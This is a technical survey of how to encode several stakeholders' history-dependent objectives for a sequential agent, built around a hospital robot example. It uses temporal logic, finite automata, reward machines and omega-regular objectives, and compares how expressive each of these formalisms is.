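# Combining several people's history-dependent objectives in one sequential agent

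## Objectives that depend on history, and the people who hold them

An agent that acts over time, such as a delivery robot or a software assistant that manages a shared calendar, often serves several people, called its stakeholders. They may care about the order in which things happen, or how often, as well as the final outcome. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) gives the example of two diners who eat the same food, but one wants dessert after the main course and the other wants it first. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) describes a care robot that must make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. A designer who wants an agent to respect such wishes has to write each one in a form that a computer can evaluate, give the agent enough memory to keep track of it, and decide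 what happens when the wishes conflict.

For example, a hospital robot might spend a shift delivering medicine, collecting laundry, visiting wards and an isolation room, disinfecting itself and recharging. The nurse wants it to deliver medicine before it touches any laundry. The infection-control officer wants it to stay out of the wards after it visits the isolation room until it has disinfected itself. The facilities manager wants it to charge two separate times, because one charge does not last the shift.

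### States, policies and traces

The usual model for such a robot is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A state might list the robot's location, its load and whether its battery is low. The probabilities account for blocked corridors and slow lifts. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached that state.

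A policy is a rule that selects actions. A Markovian policy uses only the current state, while a non-Markovian policy may use everything that has happened so far. Running a policy produces a trace, which is the sequence of states and actions s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …. The same policy can produce different traces on different runs because the environment is partly random.

In most of this work the objective takes the form of a reward, a number that the agent receives at each step. The reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current transition: the state, the action and the state that follows. The agent then tries to maximise its expected return, which is the sum

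G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that expresses time preference. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps late is worth about 35 per cent of its immediate value; with γ = 1, delay costs nothing. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, extend the model to several people in the simplest way, with one reward function per stakeholder and everything else shared.

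### Why the current state is not enough

Suppose the robot stands empty in the hospital's central corridor twice during a shift, once before fetching the medicine and again an hour later, after delivering it. Its location, load and battery status are the same both times, so the two moments are the same state in the model, and a trip from there to load laundry consists of the same transitions. The nurse objects to the trip only the first time. A Markovian reward assigns one number to each transition, so it cannot match the nurse's judgment both times.

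Objectives that depend on a count pose a similar problem. Suppose the robot receives a reward r each time it plugs in with a low battery, and the manager wants two charges per shift but sees no value in only one. Giving a single charge no value requires r = 0, but then two charges are also worth nothing. Any positive r rewards the first charge, as well as a third and fourth that the manager doesn't want.

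Markovian policies have the same limitation. Both times the empty robot is in the corridor, a Markovian policy sends it the same way or, if the policy is randomized, chooses each direction with the same probability. This doesn't matter in an ordinary MDP, where, as Alamdari and colleagues note, some Markovian policy always achieves the highest expected discounted return. But a robot that has to do both jobs in the nurse's order needs to know which of them it has already done.

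Objectives of this kind are called non-Markovian because whether a trace fulfils them depends on its history and cannot be determined from the current transition alone. They are common. In *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017) mention a robot that should bring coffee only after a request, and one that may enter a restricted area only after getting permission.

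The solution is to add the relevant history to the state. For the nurse, one bit is enough, recording whether the robot has delivered the medicine yet. The two moments in the corridor then become different states, and an ordinary reward can treat them differently. For the manager, the state has to record how far the robot has got towards a second charge. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, observed that a rich enough state can always include the relevant history, but that designers find it hard to build such states by hand. They proposed writing the objective in a temporal logic and letting an algorithm work out what the state must remember. A later alternative is the reward machine, a small finite-state machine that reads events and gives rewards according to its own state.

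### Writing the three wishes in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) began as a specification language for concurrent programs, as De Giacomo and Vardi recount in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. Its formulas start from propositions that are true or false at each step. For the robot, let m mean that it hands over medicine, l that it handles laundry, i that it is in the isolation room, w that it is in an ordinary ward, d that it disinfects itself, and c that it is on the charger. The usual connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and → ("implies") combine these propositions, and temporal operators relate one step to later ones.

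| Operator | Name | True at a given step if |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | there is a next step and φ holds there |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds now or at some later step |
| G φ | always | φ holds now and at every later step |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step from now up to that one |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ holds, or φ holds from now to the end of the trace |

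A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first step. Until is the easiest operator to get wrong. The English gloss in De Giacomo and Vardi swaps its two operands, although their formal definition has them in the right order.

Standard LTL describes infinite traces. The robot's shift ends, so it needs LTLf, which has the same syntax but applies to finite traces. On an infinite trace, GF c means that the robot keeps returning to the charger forever. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi show for formulas of this shape, it means only that c holds at the last step. A manager who wrote GF c hoping for regular charging would only require the robot to be on the charger when the shift ends. The last step also complicates "next". *LeanLTL* (2025) distinguishes a strong next, which is false at the last step because no next step exists, from a weak next, which is true there. The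 X in the table is the strong next.

The nurse's wish becomes

(¬l) U m

so that no laundry happens until medicine does. Because this is the strong until, the medicine has to arrive at some point; a robot that spent the whole shift on its charger would fail. With W in place of U it would pass. A more obvious attempt is F(m ∧ F l), "medicine, and later laundry". Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, use almost this example, a robot that should reach the kitchen before the office, to show how an expert can slip. The obvious formula is true of a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again. What excludes the early visit is an added clause with the same shape as the nurse's formula.

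The officer's wish is

G(i → (¬w W d))

Whenever the robot is in the isolation room, a ban on ward visits begins and lasts until disinfection. The G renews the ban after each visit to the isolation room. Weak until is the right choice here because a robot that leaves the isolation room and parks in a cupboard for the rest of the shift has endangered nobody, even if it never disinfects itself. *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) describes the operator as requiring the first condition to last until either the second one holds or time runs out.

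The manager needs a longer formula than one might expect:

F(c ∧ F(¬c ∧ F c))

The formula F(c ∧ F(¬c ∧ F c)) is true when the robot charges, later does not charge, and later charges again. The shorter F(c ∧ F c) does not require a second charge, because "eventually" includes the present and so a single moment on the charger satisfies both halves. For "at least n times", Menghi and colleagues offer a template that puts a next operator between the occurrences, which for two charges gives F(c ∧ X F c). This works if each charge takes one step, but if a charge lasts for several steps, one session counts as two. Only the first formula, with ¬c in the middle, requires a break between charges.

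Suppose that in a short shift the robot delivers medicine, enters the isolation room, disinfects itself, visits a ward, charges for two steps and then collects laundry. This satisfies the nurse's and the officer's formulas but not the manager's, although it would satisfy the template with the next operator. Charging once more at the end would satisfy all three.

### Three policies and no obvious winner

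A formula is true or false of a single trace, but a policy can produce many different traces. The natural score for a policy is therefore its satisfaction probability, the chance that its trace makes the formula true. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines the value of a policy under an LTL objective this way, as the expected truth value of the formula, with true counted as 1 and false as 0.

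Suppose the hospital has three policies to choose from. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Policy | Nurse | Officer | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Under A, the robot handles medicine and disinfection carefully but rarely gets to a second charge, while under C it rushes the medicine and often skips disinfection. B produces mediocre results for everyone.

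One policy dominates another if it is at least as good for every stakeholder and strictly better for at least one. No policy in the table dominates another. The nurse and the officer prefer A to B, but the manager prefers B. The nurse and the manager prefer C to A, but the officer prefers A. The manager and the officer prefer B to C, but the nurse prefers C. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy dominates it, so any switch that helps one stakeholder hurts another. If A, B and C are the only candidates, all three are Pareto-optimal.

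This could not happen with one stakeholder. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a single expected return orders all policies completely, since any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Three numbers per policy give only a partial order, so the hospital also needs an aggregation rule, which turns the stakeholders' separate scores into one ordering of policies. Different rules can select different policies. Adding the three probabilities selects A, with 1.90 against 1.80 for B and 1.75 for C. Maximizing the lowest of the three probabilities selects B, and giving the nurse strict priority selects C.

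The hospital would still be choosing an aggregation rule if it joined the three formulas with "and" and maximised the chance that all of them hold. This rule is severe, because it gives a shift that serves the nurse and the officer no more credit than a shift that serves nobody. The table also lacks the information needed to apply it. Under B, the share of shifts in which all three people get their wish could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent, depending on whether the failures fall on the same days. In addition, the entries are all probabilities, but a missed dose may matter far more than a missed charge, and the formulas do not record that difference.

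Giving each person a separate agent does not remove the problem either. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of language-model agents, each acting for one user, with a single agent acting for everyone, in 77 scenarios where the users shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The teams did worse in all four environments. With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another reached 30 per cent of the best achievable value, against 64 per cent for the single agent. The gap closed in a task where users competed to get code changes merged before a deadline. The Opus 5 team rose from 81 to 97 per cent of the best value, above the single agent's 92, once every agent had the release manager's order of priority and a team lead had cut the last change from the queue. Agents with that order and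 no lead did about as well. So the separate agents also needed someone to give them a common ranking.

A single agent without a clear rule also does badly. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models on serving several users at once and found that even the strongest often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' instructions conflicted. The tests fixed the right priorities in advance, for instance by rank within a company. The paper leaves to future work the harder case in which nobody has yet decided how to weigh the users against one another.

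### Where the subject comes from

Planning with non-Markovian rewards is the oldest research tradition behind this problem that deals directly with rewards. It began with Bacchus and colleagues, who used a logic of the past. Thiébaux and colleagues used a logic of the future, so that a planner could build the extra memory as it searched, and Brafman and colleagues used a more expressive logic on finite traces. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) gives LTLf formulas graded truth values, so that a learning agent gets frequent feedback where a true-or-false formula would give it very little.

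Formal verification contributed the logic, along with methods for checking systems against formulas and building policies from them. Surveys cited in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) find that LTL is the predominant logic for robot requirements. Verification researchers also studied a different form of the hospital's problem early on. In *Multi-Property Synthesis* (2026), Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues trace it to 2007 work on multi-objective model checking, which tests whether one policy can satisfy each of several objectives with at least a given probability, such as 0.8 for the nurse's objective and 0.5 for the manager's.

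Multi-objective reinforcement learning studies agents that learn from several rewards at once. Its older approach treats the whole set of Pareto-optimal policies as the solution. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) argues for starting instead from what the designer knows about the user's utility function, which may rule out much of that set. This is good advice for one user with several goals, but a nurse, an officer and a manager share no single utility function, so the designer has to construct one or do without. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, addresses this problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes recent work that draws on it to combine many people's views in one AI system.

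These traditions have overlapped less than the hospital example would suggest. Klassen and colleagues remark that work on planning with temporal preferences has typically dealt with one person's preferences, while Alamdari and colleagues give each stakeholder an ordinary Markovian reward. Klassen and colleagues note that the multi-stakeholder framework works just as well when each person's reward depends on the whole trace, as the nurse, the officer and the manager require.

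## Turning formulas and reward machines into memory for the agent

The three hospital formulas classify complete shifts as good or bad, but the robot must choose actions during the shift. So it needs a running record of the status of each wish. A finite automaton can serve as that record, and software can build one from a formula.

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, a start state, a set of possible inputs, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and input, and a set of accepting states. For the robot, each input is the set of propositions that are true at one step. The automaton takes one transition per step and accepts a trace if it ends in an accepting state. Every LTLf formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) build these automata with an off-the-shelf translator in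 *Do It for HER*. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but the hospital's formulas need only three or four states each.

### Automata for the nurse, the officer and the manager

Two histories can share a state if every possible continuation has the same result after both. The nurse's formula, (¬l) U m, therefore needs three states. The formula starts out undecided, becomes permanently satisfied once the robot delivers medicine, and becomes permanently violated if the robot handles laundry first.

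The officer's formula, G(i → (¬w W d)), also needs three states. In the first, the robot is clean. In the second, it has been in the isolation room and has not yet disinfected itself. In the third, it has entered a ward in that condition. The first two states are accepting, because the weak until lets a shift end before disinfection. The manager's formula, F(c ∧ F(¬c ∧ F c)), needs four states, to distinguish a long first charge from a second one.

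| Automaton | State | Next state | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Waiting (start) | Delivered if m; Spoiled if l without m | no |
| | Delivered | no change | yes |
| | Spoiled | no change | no |
| Officer | Clean (start) | Exposed if i without d | yes |
| | Exposed | Clean if d; Breach if w without d | yes |
| | Breach | no change | no |
| Manager | No charge (start) | First charge if c | no |
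| | First charge | Between charges if not c | no |
| | Between charges | Second charge if c | no |
| | Second charge | no change | yes |

The state stays the same in any case the table does not list. The short shift from the previous section (medicine, isolation room, disinfection, ward, two steps of charging, laundry) leaves the three automata in Delivered, Clean and Between charges. The first two states are accepting and the third is not, which matches the earlier verdict. One more step on the charger would move the manager's automaton to Second charge.

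A reward machine has states and transitions of the same kind, but it attaches numbers to the transitions instead of accepting or rejecting the whole trace. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) defines it as a finite set of states U, a start state u₀, a transition function δᵤ and a reward function δᵣ. The nurse's automaton becomes a reward machine if the transition from Waiting to Delivered has a reward of 1 and every other transition has a reward of 0. Designers can also write a machine directly, without a formula. A manager who dislikes a third charge could add two more states after Second charge and put a penalty on the transition into the last one.

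### Pairing the memory with the environment

The machines work with propositions, while the environment produces states and actions. A labelling function L connects them. It takes a transition, made up of a state s, an action a and the next state s′, and returns the set of propositions that are true there. The product construction then pairs each environment state s with each machine state u. When the robot takes action a in the pair (s, u), the probability of reaching (s′, u′) is

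P′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The reward δᵣ(u, u′) depends only on the current transition between pairs, so it is Markovian. This resolves the problem of the empty robot in the corridor. The robot is in the pair (corridor, Waiting) before the delivery and (corridor, Delivered) afterwards. A trip to load laundry leads to Spoiled from the first pair but does no harm from the second.

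Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, note that the best policies in the product need only the current pair. In the hospital, such a policy uses the machine state as its finite memory. The robot can update that state as it goes, without listing all the pairs in advance.

The choice of reward values still matters. With no discounting, a reward of 1 for entering Delivered makes the nurse's expected return equal to the satisfaction probability. A penalty of 1 for entering Breach makes the officer's expected return equal to the satisfaction probability minus 1, which ranks policies in the same order. Adalat and Belardinelli describe a different convention, in which the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step it spends in an accepting state. In a shift of 100 steps, a delivery at step 10 would then produce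 a total reward of 91 and a delivery at step 90 only 11, although both satisfy the nurse's formula.

### What the memory costs

With several stakeholders, the agent keeps one machine state for each. The hospital example needs up to 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations, so a model with 100 locations grows to 3,600 states. Each new stakeholder multiplies the total by the number of states in their machine. Ten stakeholders with four-state machines need 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 memory states, so the model with 100 locations grows to about 105 million states.

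These are upper bounds, because some pairs cannot occur. For example, the robot is never on the charger while the manager's machine is still in No charge. There may be few such pairs, though. In one of Kazemi and colleagues' test models, 1,296 environment states became 5,183 reachable product states, one short of four times as many. In another, 2,592 became 15,426.

A learning agent can avoid storing a separate value for each pair. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues feed the environment state and all the machine states into one neural network. Ten four-state machines would then add only 40 binary inputs, one for each machine state, but the network would still have to produce good actions in any of the million combinations that came up. Olivieri and colleagues use another shortcut, taken from earlier work on reward machines. Because the agent simulates the machine itself, it can make one real move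 and compute what would have happened from every other machine state. One trip down the hospital corridor could provide training examples for all 36 combinations.

### Agents that never stop

A robot that works around the clock has no last step at which to check for an accepting state, so its objectives concern infinite traces. The objectives that finite automata can recognise form the omega-regular class, which includes everything LTL can express. A Büchi automaton, the standard machine for this class, accepts a trace if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often while reading the trace. The formula GF c, "always return to the charger eventually", needs only one state, with an accepting transition whenever c holds.

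Some objectives are harder, such as FG ¬b, where b means that the robot breaks down. This objective requires breakdowns to stop for good at some point, but no finite history shows whether the latest breakdown was the last. A Büchi automaton for it therefore needs a choice of transitions, one of which is right only if no more breakdowns will come. The agent can make this choice as an extra action, but in an arbitrary automaton the right choice may depend on future events. Limit-deterministic Büchi automata allow choices only in an initial part, and after the first accepting transition each input determines the next state. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses a type of these automata for which the best policy in the product is also the best in the original environment.

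Giving the agent a reward of 1 for every accepting transition, the obvious choice, can favour the wrong policy. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to produce an accepting transition every ten steps with one that produces them at every step but has a 50 per cent chance of producing none at all. The second policy has a higher average reward, 0.5 per step against 0.1, but satisfies the objective with probability 0.5, whereas the first satisfies it with probability 1. Discounting with a factor close to 1 gives the same ranking.

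Their solution turns the problem into maximising the chance of reaching a final state, which they add to the product. They change each accepting transition so that it leads to this state with a small probability 1 − ζ and continues as before with probability ζ. A trace with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the final state with probability 1, while a trace with only k of them does so with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is about 3 per cent for k = 3 and ζ = 0.99. If ζ is close enough to 1, every policy that maximises the chance of reaching the final state also maximises the satisfaction probability.

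How close ζ must be to 1 depends on the environment, which the learner does not know. In 21 small test models, the largest with 122 states, the learned probabilities agreed with those from a model checker that had full access to the model. One model had a misleading path with many accepting transitions at the start and none later. In theory any ζ works there, because another path satisfies the objective with certainty, but at low values of ζ the learning algorithm rated the two paths equally. Its estimate for the misleading path fell to the true value of zero only at ζ = 0.9999.

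Reward machines that give a reward for each repetition of a task have the same weakness. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office, where a dangling wire blocks the path between two of them. The robot can take the long way round or try to fix the wire, which has a 1 in 5 chance of disabling it permanently. A reward for each completed round can make the risky repair worthwhile, since later rounds are shorter. Suppose each side of the square takes equally long. A round covers six sides with the wire in place and four once it is fixed, so the robot averages 1/6 ≈ 0.17 rewards per side if it avoids the wire and 0.8/4 = 0.2 if it tries the repair. Hahn and colleagues make the robot maximise the probability of patrolling forever first and the discounted reward second, and it learns to avoid the wire.

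Discounting also causes practical problems in tasks that never end. Kazemi and colleagues explain that the discount factor must be very close to 1 to approximate long-run behaviour, which makes learning slow and unstable, and that the required value again depends on the unknown environment. They use average reward per step instead. Their machine gives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and adds an action that, at a penalty, returns the automaton to its start state without moving the robot. Without this action, a learner that had entered a dead end in the automaton could never explore the rest of it.

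This is the same reward that failed in the office, and it works here only under two conditions. First, the agent must be able to get from any environment state to any other, so no damage can be permanent. Second, adding events to the start of a satisfying trace must never make it unsatisfying. Of the three hospital wishes, only the manager's meets the second condition. Early laundry violates the nurse's formula, and a single breach violates the officer's. The officer could instead ask that breaches eventually stop, but this is a much weaker demand.

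Within these limits, the method did well without resetting the environment during training. Kazemi and colleagues tried 200 random settings for each method on each test model. Their method had some successful settings on every model, while two earlier translations based on discounting had none on many models. This advantage disappeared when the earlier methods could restart from a good state. On the model with 5,183 product states, the earlier methods took about 3 seconds and the new method took 16.

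### Deadlines, measurements and degrees of truth

Signal temporal logic extends LTL with numerical measurements and time limits. The officer could write G(i → F[0,30] d) to require disinfection within 30 minutes of every moment in the isolation room. The agent then also has to know how much time has passed, so a finite set of states is no longer enough.

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) translates such formulas into automata with clocks. The agent's memory is a list, and each entry holds a clock reading and weights that show how far one timed obligation has progressed. A new obligation can add an entry, so the list can grow without bound. In the experiments it holds at most 50 entries, and the agent treats any obligation beyond that as a failure. Some entries are unnecessary. For the officer's deadline, the oldest clock would be enough, because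 one disinfection in time for the oldest visit also covers the later ones. The paper suggests merging related entries in future work.

The guarantee is also weaker than the one for limit-deterministic automata. A policy that achieves the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1, but a lower return gives only a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method in five simulated control tasks. The agent had to reach two regions in order, stay within safe limits and, in the harder version, return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. It satisfied the harder formula in all or nearly all trials. Agents that received up to 500 past observations, or had a recurrent network, did much worse when the deadline applied. Those agents also trained on a different reward, so the gap is not due to memory alone.

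Gómez Ruiz and colleagues keep the reward machine small and use signal temporal logic to define the events it reads. In a task where the agent had to fetch a key and open a door, their agents averaged a reward of 0.979 on a 12 × 12 grid, compared with 0.197 for agents without the machine. The 0.197 average and its spread are what one success in five training runs would produce. On a 7 × 7 grid, both kinds of agent did equally well. The method works best when each event covers a short stretch of time, as they recommend, because a label that depends on a long history makes the reward non-Markovian again. However, one of their own events, which detects a stuck cart, can span a whole episode of 500 steps.

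In the graded monitors of Adalat and Belardinelli, truth values run from 0 to 1. If d measured how much of its surface the robot had disinfected, the value of F d would be the highest value of d so far, and the value of G d would be the lowest. "And" takes the smaller of two values. The monitor stores these running values in registers, and its number of states grows only linearly with the length of the formula. In their tests, agents trained with graded monitors did at least as well as those trained with true-or-false ones, and learned faster in some environments. But the small state count understates the memory the agent needs, because their product adds the monitor's state to the environment's and leaves out the registers. The reward depends on stored values such as the highest d so far, so the agent must also see the registers for the reward to be Markovian.

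Olivieri and colleagues change the labelling function instead. They object that designers usually write it by hand for each task, as a black box that is prone to errors and hides part of the objective. In their language, a proposition can be a statement such as "the distance to the shelf is below r, the item is H123 and its weight is under 10", and a general-purpose solver checks it at every step. The full language is undecidable (no algorithm can settle every question about its formulas), so they drop the operators that compare a quantity's current value with its value at the next step. The remaining language translates into ordinary LTLf, with one proposition per statement, so the automaton and the product are the same as before.

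Early in training, the agent rarely satisfies such a formula, so it seldom receives a reward. Olivieri and colleagues combine the examples computed from other machine states with a technique that treats the place where a failed attempt ended as if it had been the goal. In a simulated car park, only agents trained with both techniques learned the hardest of four tasks.

### One set of labels for all stakeholders

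With several machines, it also matters that they work from the same labels. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues define the machines so that they share one set of propositions and one labelling function, and differ only in their transition and reward functions.

Suppose a pharmacist joins the hospital's stakeholders and wants the robot to report back after each delivery of medicine. The nurse's detector registers m when the drawer opens at the bedside, while the pharmacist's registers m when the robot scans the patient's wristband. If the drawer opens but the scan fails, the nurse's machine advances and the pharmacist's does not. A planner that treats m as a single event has no transition to that combination of states, so its satisfaction probabilities are wrong. The hospital can fix this by defining separate propositions for the drawer and the scan and asking each person which one they mean. They may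 still want different things, but the disagreement will then appear in their formulas, where an aggregation rule can handle it.

The people involved must also agree on what each label covers. The officer's automaton is built on the assumption that the isolation room is not an ordinary ward. If someone else's detector for w covers every room with a bed, the robot breaks the officer's rule as soon as it enters the isolation room, unless it is disinfecting itself at that step.

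*Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a team of agents whose machines do not receive the same events. One agent has to close a leaking pipe and unlock a door, and a second has to go through the door and start a generator. Starting the generator before the pipe is closed ruins the task. The second agent can observe the door but not the pipe, so it cannot tell from its record of events whether starting the generator is safe. When agents do share an event, Corazza and colleagues require all their machines to register it together. A single robot can easily meet this requirement by sending one detector's labels to every stakeholder's machine. If a label is wrong, however, every machine that uses it is wrong at the same time.

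## What temporal logic, reward machines and ordinary rewards can each express

Before the hospital can combine its stakeholders' wishes, someone has to express each one as an LTL formula, a reward machine, or an ordinary reward for single transitions. The choice of formalism matters because some formalisms can express rankings of policies that others cannot. Subramani and colleagues worked out these differences for 17 formalisms.

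Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms for specifying objectives, where an objective ranks every policy in an environment, with ties allowed. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. A single ranking that only the other can produce, in a single environment, is enough to show that it cannot. They determined whether the first formalism can express the second for all 289 ordered pairs, including each formalism paired with itself.

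Five of the formalisms, including LTL, reward machines and limit-average reward (the average reward per step over an endless trace), can each produce a ranking that the other four cannot. Some more abstract formalisms can express all of these, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no such formalism is tractable to optimise in general. Their conclusion that no formalism is both the most expressive and easy to optimise therefore depends on this suspicion as well as on proofs about expressiveness.

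The judgment is plausible. One of the abstract formalisms may need a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state. For a hospital model with 100 locations and five actions, that is 50,000 reward functions. Another formalism applies an arbitrary function to a single discounted return. It is powerful because the designer can choose rewards that give every trace a different return, which lets the function recover the whole trace from the return's digits. In the same hospital model, a standard 64-bit number would have enough digits for only about three steps.

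### Wishes that one language can express and another cannot

Suppose the robot charges every morning and evening at one of two chargers. The facilities manager wants it to alternate chargers to spread the wear, and doesn't mind which comes first. The state includes the time of day but not the charger the robot used last. An ordinary reward cannot express this preference. It must give more reward for charger 2 in the evening to rank "charger 1, then 2" above "charger 1 both times", but more for charger 1 in the evening to rank "charger 2, then 1" above "charger 2 both times". A reward machine can track the last charger used and reward a change, and an LTL formula can require one.

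The officer's wish shows a difference between LTL and reward machines. Suppose the robot works around the clock, and on each round it enters a ward without disinfecting itself with probability α. The probability that it keeps the officer's rule for n rounds is (1 − α)ⁿ. This stays at 1 if α = 0 and otherwise falls towards 0 as n grows. The table compares the satisfaction probability of the officer's formula with the expected return from a reward machine that gives a penalty of 1 for the first breach. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per round, that return is −α/(1 − γ(1 − α)).

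| α | Satisfaction probability | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.92 |

The LTL value jumps from 1 to 0 as soon as α is positive, while the machine's value changes gradually. Subramani and colleagues proved that no discounted reward machine can reproduce this jump. Discounting makes the return depend mainly on a limited number of early steps, and a small change in the policy has only a small effect on those steps. If a machine gave every policy with a positive α the same value, it would have to give that value to the perfectly careful policy too.

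The jump suits an officer who regards any risk of a breach as unacceptable. But the formula also gives a robot that slips once in a million rounds the same score, 0, as one that slips every second round. If the hardware makes some slips unavoidable, all policies score 0 and the formula can't rank them. This problem disappears in a shift with a fixed number of steps, because the satisfaction probability then changes gradually too. A reward machine that counts steps and gives the reward on the last one can then reproduce the formula's ranking.

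LTL has a different weakness: a formula can only be true or false of a trace. Suppose the nurse would most like the medicine at the bedside, would accept it at the ward desk, and objects only if it never arrives. If nothing in the environment is random, a policy that always makes the same choice in the same state produces just one trace, so no formula can strictly rank three such policies. A formula can put the bedside above the other two outcomes, or non-delivery below them, but not both. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 express the full ranking.

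Events that happen only early on don't affect limit-average reward. Suppose a robot's first trip is either to deliver a patient's medicine or to collect laundry, and afterwards it patrols the corridors forever. A bonus of 1,000 for the delivery adds 1 to the average over the first thousand steps, 0.001 over the first million, and nothing in the limit, so the two policies tie. A discounted reward for the delivery ranks them correctly, and so does the formula F m ("the medicine is eventually delivered").

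Some objectives cannot be expressed in any of these languages. The officer might require at least 95 per cent of shifts to be free of breaches but not care about any improvement beyond that. Subramani and colleagues proved that giving each trace a number and taking the expected value can fail to express this kind of threshold. If safe shifts get higher numbers, the expected value keeps rising as their share grows beyond 95 per cent.

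It is debatable whether a language should accommodate such a wish. Suppose policy X is safe in 96 per cent of shifts and policy Y in 90 per cent, and the officer prefers X because only X meets the threshold. Now suppose a coin toss before each shift decides whether the robot follows the chosen policy or one that is never safe. The figures become 48 and 45 per cent, both below the threshold, so the officer no longer has a preference. This violates independence, an axiom of standard decision theory, which holds that mixing two options with the same third option should not change which is better. Someone who accepts all the theory's axioms never needs more than one number per trace to express their preferences, at least when only finitely many traces are possible. Subramani and colleagues raise this as a reason to doubt that the more expressive formalisms have much to add.

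### Why some researchers call reward machines weaker than LTL

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) describes reward machines as less expressive than LTL and equivalent to regular expressions, which are patterns for finite sequences. This does not contradict the finding that reward machines and LTL can each express something the other cannot, because the two claims concern different things.

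Shao compares sets of traces. No finite part of a trace shows whether the whole trace satisfies the formula GF c, "always return to the charger eventually", so a finite automaton that accepts or rejects after a finite number of steps cannot recognise the set of infinite traces that satisfy it. Subramani and colleagues compare rankings of policies, which depend on the size of the rewards as well as on which traces the machine can tell apart. A reward machine can therefore rank the nurse's three outcomes, which a single formula cannot do.

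Even for specifying sets of traces, LTL has an advantage only when the traces are infinite. On finite traces, a two-state automaton can check whether the robot spent an even number of steps on the charger, but no LTLf formula can.

### If only the best policy matters

If a designer intends to use only the best policy, the reward need not rank all policies by their probability of satisfying the formula, as long as every policy that maximises the reward also maximises that probability. The translation from formula to reward has to guarantee this without using the transition probabilities, because a learning agent does not know them.

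Discounted rewards fail even this weaker test. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved that some LTL formulas have no suitable discounted reward machine if the environment stays as it is. For example, the simplest machine for "eventually deliver the medicine" gives a reward of 1 on delivery. Suppose a slow route takes 100 steps and always succeeds, while a fast one takes 10 steps but leaves the robot permanently stuck one time in ten. With γ = 0.99, the slow route has an expected discounted reward of 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 and the fast one 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.81, so the robot takes the less reliable route. With γ = 0.9999 it takes the safe route, but it would again choose the less reliable one if the safe route were slow enough.

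Changing the environment helps, as Hahn and colleagues do by adding a final state to the product. Alur and colleagues also proved that for simple "always" and "eventually" objectives, no reduction to discounted rewards can guarantee that a policy with a nearly optimal return also has a nearly optimal satisfaction probability. In the officer's table, for example, the policy with α = 0.0001 comes within 0.01 of the best return but is certain to break the rule at some point.

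Average reward can express more objectives if the reward can depend on memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) considers a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. Under any memoryless reward, a car that visits once and then drives around forever has the same long-run average as a car that never visits. A reward machine can separate the two by counting the visits and giving a reward of 1 per step while the count is exactly one. Similarly, for the nurse's formula, a machine that gives a reward of 1 for every step in Delivered has a long-run average equal to the probability that the medicine arrives before any laundry.

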